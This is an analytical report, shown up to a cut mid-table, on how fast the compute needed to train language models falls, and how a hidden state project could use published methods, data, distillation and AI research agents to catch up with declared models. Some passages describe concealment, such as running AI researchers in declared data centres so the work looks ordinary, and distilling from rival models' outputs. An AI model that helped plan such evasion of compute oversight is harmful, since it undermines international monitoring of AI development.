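"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a best estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which people usually round to 3×. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, has since recalculated the interval with updated data and now gives 1.5× to 64×.

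The figure covers only pre-training, and its data ends before reasoning models existed. Over nine years it compounds to a saving of about 22,000×, but Ho and colleagues never observed this saving directly for any pair of models. They warn against assuming that today's methods would let a tiny model match a much larger one.

### Three families of Llama models

The Rosetta Stone paper replaced loss with a capability score. Ho and colleagues assumed that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve $\sigma$, which runs from 0 to 100 percent:

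$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting this relationship to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks put all the models on one scale, including pairs that had never been evaluated on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of that scale.

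They then related capability to training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

The slope $k$ says how much capability extra compute buys, and $b_m$ measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data. (It has nothing to do with the benchmark label $b$ above.) Take two models with the same capability, where the later one has higher quality by $\Delta b$. Setting their capabilities equal gives

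$$\frac{F_{\text{earlier}}}{F_{\text{later}}} = e^{\Delta b / k}.$$

If $\Delta b$ is the gain in quality over one year, this ratio is the yearly fall in required compute.

To find $k$, an analyst needs models that differ in compute but not in methods. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times as much compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. Quality rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models, so the central estimate is that the required compute falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ each year.

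These 12 models largely determine the answer. The table shows the result with each family's slope used alone:

| Family | Slope $k$ | Yearly gain $\Delta b$ | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

A smaller slope raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes less of the observed improvement to compute and more to better methods, and it makes each unit of improvement from better methods equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

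The 6× estimate tracks the models that were most capable at each time, so it also doesn't quite measure how fast a follower's required compute falls. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the highest quality $b_m$, which get the most from their compute, the rate rose to 9×, with estimates from 3× to 40×. That is closer to the catch-up rate. They also excluded distilled models from the main analysis. Scher thought this was a mistake for measuring catch-up, since developers use existing models to train new ones. Including distilled models left the central estimate at about 5×.

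The simplest variant uses ordinary regression to fit $k$ and a steady yearly gain to all the models together, and puts the gain at 20× a year, with a 95 percent interval of 7× to 40×. But compute and methods both improved steadily over the same years, so regression cannot easily separate their effects. Using the slope of capability against compute across all models, and ignoring dates at that stage, underestimates the rate at about 3× because it attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

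### Labs choose their compute

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill raises a deeper problem with the 2024 estimate. The estimate's equations assume that every lab has equally good methods in a given year. But some labs have better methods than others, and a lab decides how much compute and data to use knowing how good its methods are.

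To see why this matters, ignore the parameter term and the loss floor. The scaling law then becomes

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is how much better a lab's methods are than the average for that year. The growth rate of data efficiency is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. Nobody observes $\epsilon$, so the fit leaves it out. Suppose labs with better methods can get by with less data. Models trained on more data then tend to have worse methods, data looks less useful than it is, and the estimate of $\beta$ comes out too small. Dividing by it makes progress look too fast. If the labs with the best methods also have the most data, the error runs the other way.

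Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much labs are assumed to differ.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated growth rate of data efficiency is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper's fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means the estimated rate is nine times too high. Because the factor of nine applies to the growth rate rather than the yearly multiple, a 3× yearly gain that came entirely from data efficiency would fall to $3^{1/9} \approx 1.13$, or 13 percent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of $\beta$ could differ for other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes its low value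 to the size of the models in its data.

Estimating $k$ within a single family, as the Rosetta Stone paper does, avoids part of the problem because methods barely vary inside a family, but the estimate then relies on only 12 models. Experiments that vary methods and compute separately would be better evidence, and Ho and Whitfill have since called for them in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

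### The estimates side by side

In a 2026 literature review for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho lists the estimates above and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who modelled the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

| Estimate | Method | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, updated data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model of task length | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
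| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Slope from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
| Same paper | Slope from Llama families, most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× (across families) |
| Same paper | Lines through cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× (across levels) |
| Same paper | Regression on all models | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000× (across levels) |
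| Scher, 2025 | Lines, weighted average | 57× | Same lines |
| Scher, 2025 | Overall belief | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho, 2026 | Overall judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, some only show how far results vary between model families or capability levels, and the last two are personal judgements. The estimates share much of their data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

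Ho has little confidence in his figure of 10× and says his estimate might change from day to day. The figure is meant to include all training compute, not just pre-training. He cites one comparison that doesn't depend on a large dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which works out to 2× to 5× a year. He suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, and that some of the gains appear only in large training runs.

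For a hidden project, 10× a year seems a sensible starting point. It may be low, because Ho was judging software progress in general and a follower has advantages that a leader lacks. Across his interval, the dates vary widely. A requirement of $10^{26}$ FLOP falls to $10^{25}$ in 3.3 years at 2× a year, in one year at 10×, and in seven months at 50×.

### Known biases

Developers may train their models to do well on popular benchmarks without making them much better at anything else. If newer models do this more, progress looks faster than it is. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading labs had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the benchmarks with published results, a difference that could easily be chance. At the average Llama slope, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in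 compute. An error of that size would matter in an estimate of progress over one year but much less over several, as long as the gap isn't growing.

The choice of tests can mislead even if nobody targets them. Artificial Analysis had added tests of agents that use tools, which hardly anyone was training models for in 2023. Early models do badly on the index as a result, making later models' gains look larger than they are. Scher accepts this, reasoning that people care about the tasks AI does now.

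Most compute estimates cover only pre-training. Scher believed post-training added less than 10 percent to the compute of the great majority of his models, but he knew of exceptions such as Grok 4. Suppose a line spans one year and the last model on it used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. That model's real compute is twice the recorded figure, so a measured rate of 16× should be 8×.

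Estimates based only on pre-training, like the 2024 one, err in the opposite direction because they miss the gains from later stages, which can be large. Besides the roughly tenfold saving from early reasoning models, Epoch AI lists an estimate that single post-training techniques are usually worth 5× to 30×. Anthropic has used an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training, without explaining where it came from. There is too little public data on post-training compute to derive a reliable trend from these figures.

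**Noisy compute estimates.** The line method picks the model with the lowest estimated compute, so it tends to pick models whose compute has been underestimated. If estimates for five equally efficient models are off by random factors of up to 3 in either direction, the lowest will typically be about half the true value. The lowest estimate falls as developers release more models, even if methods don't improve. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models.

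Many leading developers don't publish enough information to estimate how much compute their models used, so those models are missing from the data. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may well have used less compute, but Scher had no good estimate for it. Including it would have made Scher's trend line less steep. Shah, however, expected missing models to make the measured rate too low in most cases, since some of them are probably more efficient than any model in the data.

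### How two forecasts turned out

Scher and Shah each forecast the least compute with which any model would reach an index score of 65 by 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and Scher gave its index score as 65.9.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall in a year |
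|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 20× |
| Shah | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $1 \times 10^{24}$ | 13× |

The index changed before the year ended. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that version 3.0, which the forecasts used, ended in December 2025. Version 4.0 dropped three of the ten tests and added harder ones, and several more revisions followed before the deadline. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the best models had scored 73 on the old scale and scored 50 or below on the new one. On 6 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Read literally, the forecasts were about a score that the best model hadn't reached eight weeks before the deadline.

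The starting score is also doubtful. The ten test results in LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* average 57, not 65.9. The higher figure may belong to DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. That would shift the starting date by two months but probably change the compute very little, because the two models share a design.

A rough conversion between the scales is still possible. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* gives V3.2-Exp a score of 33, apparently on version 4.0. So 57 on the old scale corresponds to about 33 on the new one, and 73 to about 50. A score of 65 is halfway between 57 and 73, so it converts to roughly 41 or 42.

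At least one small model seems to have cleared that bar. Labellerr's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* reports a score of 43 for the Alibaba model of that name, probably also on version 4.0. (On a later version, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Reasoning)* gives the same model 18, which shows how little a score means without its version number.) The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, pre-training took

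$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That figure is inside both intervals. It is about twice Shah's central forecast, more than three times Scher's, and a sixfold fall from DeepSeek's $3.8 \times 10^{24}$. The result depends on the assumed token count. The model would match Scher's central forecast with 11 trillion tokens and Shah's with 17 trillion. With more than about 56 trillion, it would fall outside Shah's interval but stay well inside Scher's.

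Some other model may have reached the same level with less compute, so sixfold is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. Both intervals probably contain the true figure, and a fall of only 3× now looks unlikely for this capability level. It is still unclear whether 13× or 20× was the better forecast.

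## Adjusting the rate for a small hidden project

The starting figure of 10× a year is for a whole field, in which thousands of researchers publish, change jobs and copy one another, and compute budgets keep growing. A hidden project has a fixed stock of chips and a small staff who can't ask outsiders for help. But it can read everything the field publishes, so it doesn't have to make all the progress itself. How much of the 10× gain it gets depends on where the savings come from, because some appear only in large training runs and others depend on data or know-how that companies keep private.

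### Savings that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to try to reproduce the 22,000× saving in compute that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, swapping one part of a modern model for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Their test model was a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters.

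Most of the parts made little difference. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by 1.17×, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule by less than 5 percent. The largest saving, 1.87×, came from moving the step that normalises the model's internal signals. The savings also overlapped. If they had multiplied, reverting four parts together would have increased the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the increase was only 1.33×. The complete modern model needed 7.9× less compute than an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for other improvements, including better data, brings the total saving to about 76×, which is still 290 times too small.

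Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the gap between them widened as compute grew. Because the saving changes with scale, they define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale rather than a single number. If an old method uses compute $C$ and a new method reaches the same performance with $C/f(C)$, then $f(C)$ is the gain at that scale.

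Their fitted curves allow a worked example. Loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 falls as $86.2\,C^{-0.093}$ for the transformer and $39.7\,C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM. The two models perform equally well when

$$86.2\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-0.093} = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad f(C) \approx \frac{C^{0.28}}{4{,}200}.$$

Switching from an LSTM to a transformer improves compute efficiency by about 7× at $10^{16}$ FLOP and 50× at $10^{19}$ FLOP. A transformer therefore needs about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to match an LSTM trained with $10^{19}$ FLOP.

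Correcting how developers divided compute between parameters and training data also gave larger gains at larger scale. Until 2022, many developers followed a rule that gave too little to data, which wasted more compute as models grew. For a model trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical amount in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352× efficiency gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× to correcting that rule and 2.6× to everything else. Together these make about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, compared with 2.8× a year for the original 22,000×. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20× for the whole period, less than the improvement in hardware.

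The 3,360× figure is uncertain because it extends the curves to a compute budget more than 50,000 times larger than that of any transformer in the scaling experiments. The largest had 29 million parameters and took roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to train. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, the total would be 485×, and if it were 25 percent larger, the total would be 35,860×. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

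A hidden project would gain more than the 20×, because a thousand H100e running for a year perform over a billion times more operations than the $10^{16}$ FLOP at which gains were that small. The project would use transformers and benefit from them fully. But so did the developer of the declared model, so the switch from LSTMs can't help the project catch up. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The efficiency of these models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. The useful baseline for a hidden project is the set of methods used to train the model it wants to match.

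Scale dependence also means that part of the measured progress came from bigger training runs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes supposes that transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at 2018 scale and by ten times that factor at 2025 scale. A statistical model that assumes the same gain at every scale would show an extra tenfold improvement between those years, even if nobody had invented anything after 2018.

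Tillman estimates the size of this effect in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency improved 21,400× from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it improved 155×, doubling every 13 months. The rate drops from about 3.5× a year to 1.9×, and most of the remaining gain comes from the single switch from LSTMs to transformers.

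That correction matters most for estimates like the 2024 one, which fit one steady rate to models whose compute was growing. Scher's trend lines track the model that reaches a fixed score with the least compute, so they already measure what a follower with limited compute would need, and halving their rates would overcorrect.

### Better data

Ho notes in his review for Epoch AI that models improved a lot in the year before he wrote it without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain. Better data can explain it, and Beren Millidge makes the case for data in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. He describes Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's much older Llama 2 as practically identical in design and training set-up, and attributes Qwen3's large lead to having more data, and data much closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary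 web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

This conflicts with the Gundlach results less than it seems. Replying to a discussion of Millidge's post, a co-author of that paper said that their framework measures loss, and that the link between loss and performance on real tasks isn't well understood. Better training data could greatly improve a model's exam answers while hardly changing its error in predicting a fixed collection of web text.

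Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, with budgets of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year.

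Everything in that experiment was public, so a hidden project could have gotten the full 15× gain by downloading it. Private data would cost more to collect but is also easy to copy. At about four bytes per token, the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 take up roughly 150 terabytes, which fits on eight large hard drives. If the state can order its own AI company to hand over its training data, the project gets the results of years of collection and cleaning at almost no cost. Data that only the rival's companies hold would be harder to get. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert-written examples to AI developers, at around $1 billion each. A secret project would struggle to place orders that size without anyone noticing.

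Better data filtering probably helps small developers more than large ones, unlike better architectures, which have helped large developers most. Patel and Han suspect that large models can absorb low-quality text without much harm, and that strict filtering would leave them with too little to read. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of a dataset to keep grows with compute, in proportion to $C^{0.25}$ for one large web collection and $C^{0.14}$ for another. A project with a hundredth of a leader's compute should therefore keep between a third and a half as much of the data. Tillman cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the stronger claim that, with enough compute, not filtering at all is best.

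### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes sorts progress since 2018 into five kinds, which differ in how easily a hidden project could get them. He says he has never trained a language model, so his numbers are best read as an informed outsider's guesses.

| Source of progress | Byrnes's estimate | What it means for a hidden project |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods since the transformer | About 10× in total | Mostly published |
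| Methods for handling long texts | Important, but he can't put a number on it | Several published |
| Tuning code for particular chips | 3× to 20×, with a ceiling | Depends on its engineers and hardware |
| Better data, including text from stronger models | Large, no overall figure | Public part free, private part varies |
| New kinds of training and tools, such as reinforcement learning | Doesn't fit an efficiency measure | Idea public, training environments often private |

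Tuning for particular chips helps them perform operations faster but doesn't reduce how many operations a model needs, so it belongs in the utilisation term of the hardware formula, not the catch-up rate.

Byrnes's check on his own figures shows the difference. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from tuning, 5× from learning methods and 8× from data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP required, by a combined 40×, or 1.7× a year, which is close to what Patel and Han measured.

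Both results are far below 10×, and they are a plausible lower limit for a project that relies on public pre-training methods. They leave out reinforcement learning and most synthetic data, which have driven much of the recent improvement, and the models are tiny. They are not a good guide to what a state with its own leading AI company could achieve.

### What leaks and what stays secret

Published papers contain only part of what a developer knows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared progress from company secrets using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to explain each model's score by its training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remainder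 to the individual model.

Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Efficiency differed more between developers, by a factor of up to 61. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much from their compute as models near the bottom. This suggests that having a company's methods doesn't guarantee a good result, and a small project may get only one or two attempts.

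Among the major developers, the least compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally, or roughly 7-fold each. For a project with only the shared progress, the compute needed would have fallen about 2.7-fold a year instead of 7-fold. The company-specific part may overstate the effect of secret methods, because it includes the benefit of training on text from stronger models.

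Secret methods also leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them with several times less compute. Researchers also talk and change employers. If methods always leak after the same interval, the compute a follower needs falls as fast as the leader's, only later. In that case, the forecast needs a one-off delay to account for secrecy. A lower yearly rate makes sense only if some methods never leak.

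Epoch AI doubts that copying lets companies overcome a tenfold compute disadvantage, partly because the leaders copy them too. That objection is weaker for a secret project, because the leaders can't copy its work. A project trying to match its own state's declared model may not need leaks, since the government can probably supply the code, the data and some of the people who built it.

Barnett notes that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Copying a known method takes less talent than inventing one, which is another reason to expect a hidden project to copy.

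### Compute for experiments

To find its own efficiency gains, a project needs chips to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on eight H100s, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no training, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform in under two minutes.

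Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues expect that they might slow it substantially. They disagree partly because Barnett counts each innovation the same, whether it saves 5 percent or 90 percent, while Gundlach and colleagues find that two changes account for most of the savings they can explain. The transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its value appeared only as developers scaled it up. A hidden project could therefore make many small discoveries on a few chips and still overlook a method that looks unremarkable until someone tries it at scale.

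Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that needed real training, compute grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, Barnett projects a median of $10^{24}$ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e could then run about 13 such experiments in a year, but would have no compute left to train the final model. Barnett's figures omit failed experiments and private research, which would raise the compute needed, though researchers short of compute would also find ways to use less.

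*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from company accounts that final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. A company that follows others should be able to skip many of the experiments that precede a final run. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. If a hidden project divided its chips as these companies divide their spending, a cluster capable of $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP a year would have only $1.2$ to $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the final run. A project that copies a known recipe could have much more of its compute left for that run.

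### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do part of this research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. This could ease a secret project's shortage of people, because a few trusted engineers could direct many AI agents and fewer well-known researchers would have to disappear from public view.

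Agents can also look for training savings directly. *A-Train* (2026), from November, describes a system in which coding agents change both the learning algorithm and the code that runs it, so that training reaches a target quality in less time. Earlier results were modest. *Aster* (2026), from February, reports that its AI system cut the record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, or 1.6 percent. Two earlier AI systems had contributed 0.9 and 1.3 percent. The contest had already brought the time down from 45 minutes, so little easy progress remained. February's systems are also a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of the year.

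Choosing what to work on may be harder for AI than doing the work. When comparing pairs of safety proposals in *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, the model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on the better one 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. A copying project needs less of that judgement. For instance, researchers can improve a dataset by training small models on different versions and keeping the version that works best. Patel and Han think automated researchers might speed up such work a lot.

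It is unclear how far this can go with a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace research compute. In its basic model the two are strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. If useful experiments must instead grow along with the largest training runs, labour and compute become strong complements, and extra researchers achieve little without more chips. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. They calculate that, after full automation, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about 18 months if no other bottleneck appeared. Such a bottleneck seems most likely in a small hidden cluster.

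*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. On a hidden cluster, all three share the same chips. But the state could run its AI researchers in declared data centres, where their work might look like ordinary programming, and perhaps run small experiments there too. Only the large experiments and the final training run would then need hidden chips.

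### A procedure for adjusting the rate

The simplest way to adjust the rate is to write it as a power of ten and change the exponent. A 30 percent discount, for example, turns 10× a year into $10^{0.7} \approx 5\times$ a year. The size of each adjustment below is a judgement, because nobody has measured the progress of a secret project.

1. Correct for scale. Cut the exponent by up to half if the published rate comes from a model fitted to ever larger training runs, and leave it alone if it comes from the cheapest models at a fixed score. Ho's 10× draws on both kinds of evidence, so a cut of about 30 percent, to 5×, seems reasonable. Some of the savings behind it come from training on stronger models' outputs, and anyone who counts distillation separately should remove those too.

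2. Decide whose methods the project can use. If it only has to match its own state's declared model, make no further cut. If it has to match a rival's model, add a delay of six to twelve months for methods to leak. If important methods or data are likely to stay secret for good, halve the exponent instead, which turns 5× into about 2.2×.

3. Ask whether the open field will keep its pace. An agreement that caps declared training runs would probably slow the discovery of methods that pay off only at scale, and one that also restricts efficiency research could slow the rest. Lower the rate for years after such limits take effect, but not for methods already published.

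4. Set aside compute for experiments. This reduces the compute available for the final run and leaves the rate unchanged. A fifth of the total might be enough for a project copying a well-documented recipe. One that has to find its own methods might need 80 to 90 percent, as the companies' accounts suggest.

5. Raise the rate for AI-led research if the project has capable agents and enough chips to test their ideas. Doubling the speed of research doubles the exponent, so 5× becomes 25×. If AI is already speeding up the whole field, a recent published rate includes some of that effect, and the increase should be smaller.

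The choice of case changes how long the project must wait for its compute requirement to fall tenfold:

| Case | Adjusted rate per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Target is a rival's model, and key methods stay secret | 2.2× | 2.9 years |
| Target is the state's own declared model | 5× | 17 months |
| Same target, with AI doubling the speed of research | 25× | 9 months |

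## Counting what distillation from declared models saves

A hidden project can save compute through distillation, which means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) instead of having it learn everything from raw data. The teacher can be a declared model belonging to the rival or to the project's own state. The saving depends on whether the project can get the teacher's text, its internal probabilities or its weights.

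### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token came next. After "The capital of Australia is", that token is "Canberra". A teacher model might give Canberra a probability of 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. A student model that learns to reproduce those probabilities also learns which wrong answers are plausible, so it learns more from each passage.

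Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the loss for this method as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\tau^2 \sum_{a} p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a)$$

where the sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. A temperature $\tau$ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Developers can also mix it with the ordinary next-token loss, using a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

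$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

Busbridge and colleagues set both $\lambda$ and $\tau$ to 1, so their students learned only from the teacher. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for at least the most likely tokens at every position in the text. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can calculate these probabilities, but a chat service normally returns only text.

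Developers who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train on its text. They collect questions, have the teacher answer them, throw out the bad answers and train the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the intermediate steps. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one such project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

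A teacher model can also write the student's tasks or grade its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes users who had its Claude models grade answers against a rubric, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Others had Claude generate tens of thousands of tasks for a student to train on. These methods also require only the teacher's text output. But the student has to find its own solutions, so more of the computing happens on the project's own chips than when the student copies answers.

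### Measured savings

The classic example is DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with only 3 percent as much training compute. Both models were tiny by current standards.

Busbridge and colleagues ran a much larger test, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of training data. The saving depends on how much compute the student gets, so they don't give a single figure. With a modest amount of data, a student that learned from a teacher did better than one that learned from raw text. This advantage disappeared with enough data or compute, though larger students kept it for longer. Distillation therefore helps most when a developer wants a fairly large model but lacks the compute to train it fully, as a hidden project does.

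Those experiments cover only pre-training. For reasoning, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with distillation on the same Qwen model, which has 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of the much larger R1, it scored 72.6 percent.

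Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also gives the compute used. It starts with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55 percent on the same exam. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4 percent and took 1,800 GPU-hours. In this version of distillation, the student wrote its own attempts and learned from the probabilities that a larger Qwen3 model gave to each token.

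A tenfold saving in one stage is not a tenfold saving overall. If reinforcement learning would have taken a share $s$ of the total training compute, and distillation makes that stage ten times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/10}.$$

The overall saving from distillation is 1.1× if reinforcement learning is a tenth of total training compute, 1.8× if it is half, and 5.3× if it is nine-tenths. If reinforcement learning keeps taking a larger share of training compute, distillation will save a follower more than it used to.

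### Three compute bills

Someone has to train the teacher, run it to produce the training signal, and train the student. In a simplified form of the formula that Busbridge and colleagues use, the total compute is

$$C = \underbrace{6 N_T D_T}_{\text{training the teacher}} + \underbrace{2 N_T D_S}_{\text{running the teacher}} + \underbrace{6 N_S D_S}_{\text{training the student}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens, and the subscripts stand for teacher and student. Suppose the teacher is a declared model that took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token, and the student uses 20 billion. The table compares pre-training the student on the teacher's full probabilities with later training on the teacher's text.

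| Bill (FLOP) | Full probabilities, 10 trillion tokens | Text, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | $1 \times 10^{26}$ | $1 \times 10^{26}$ |
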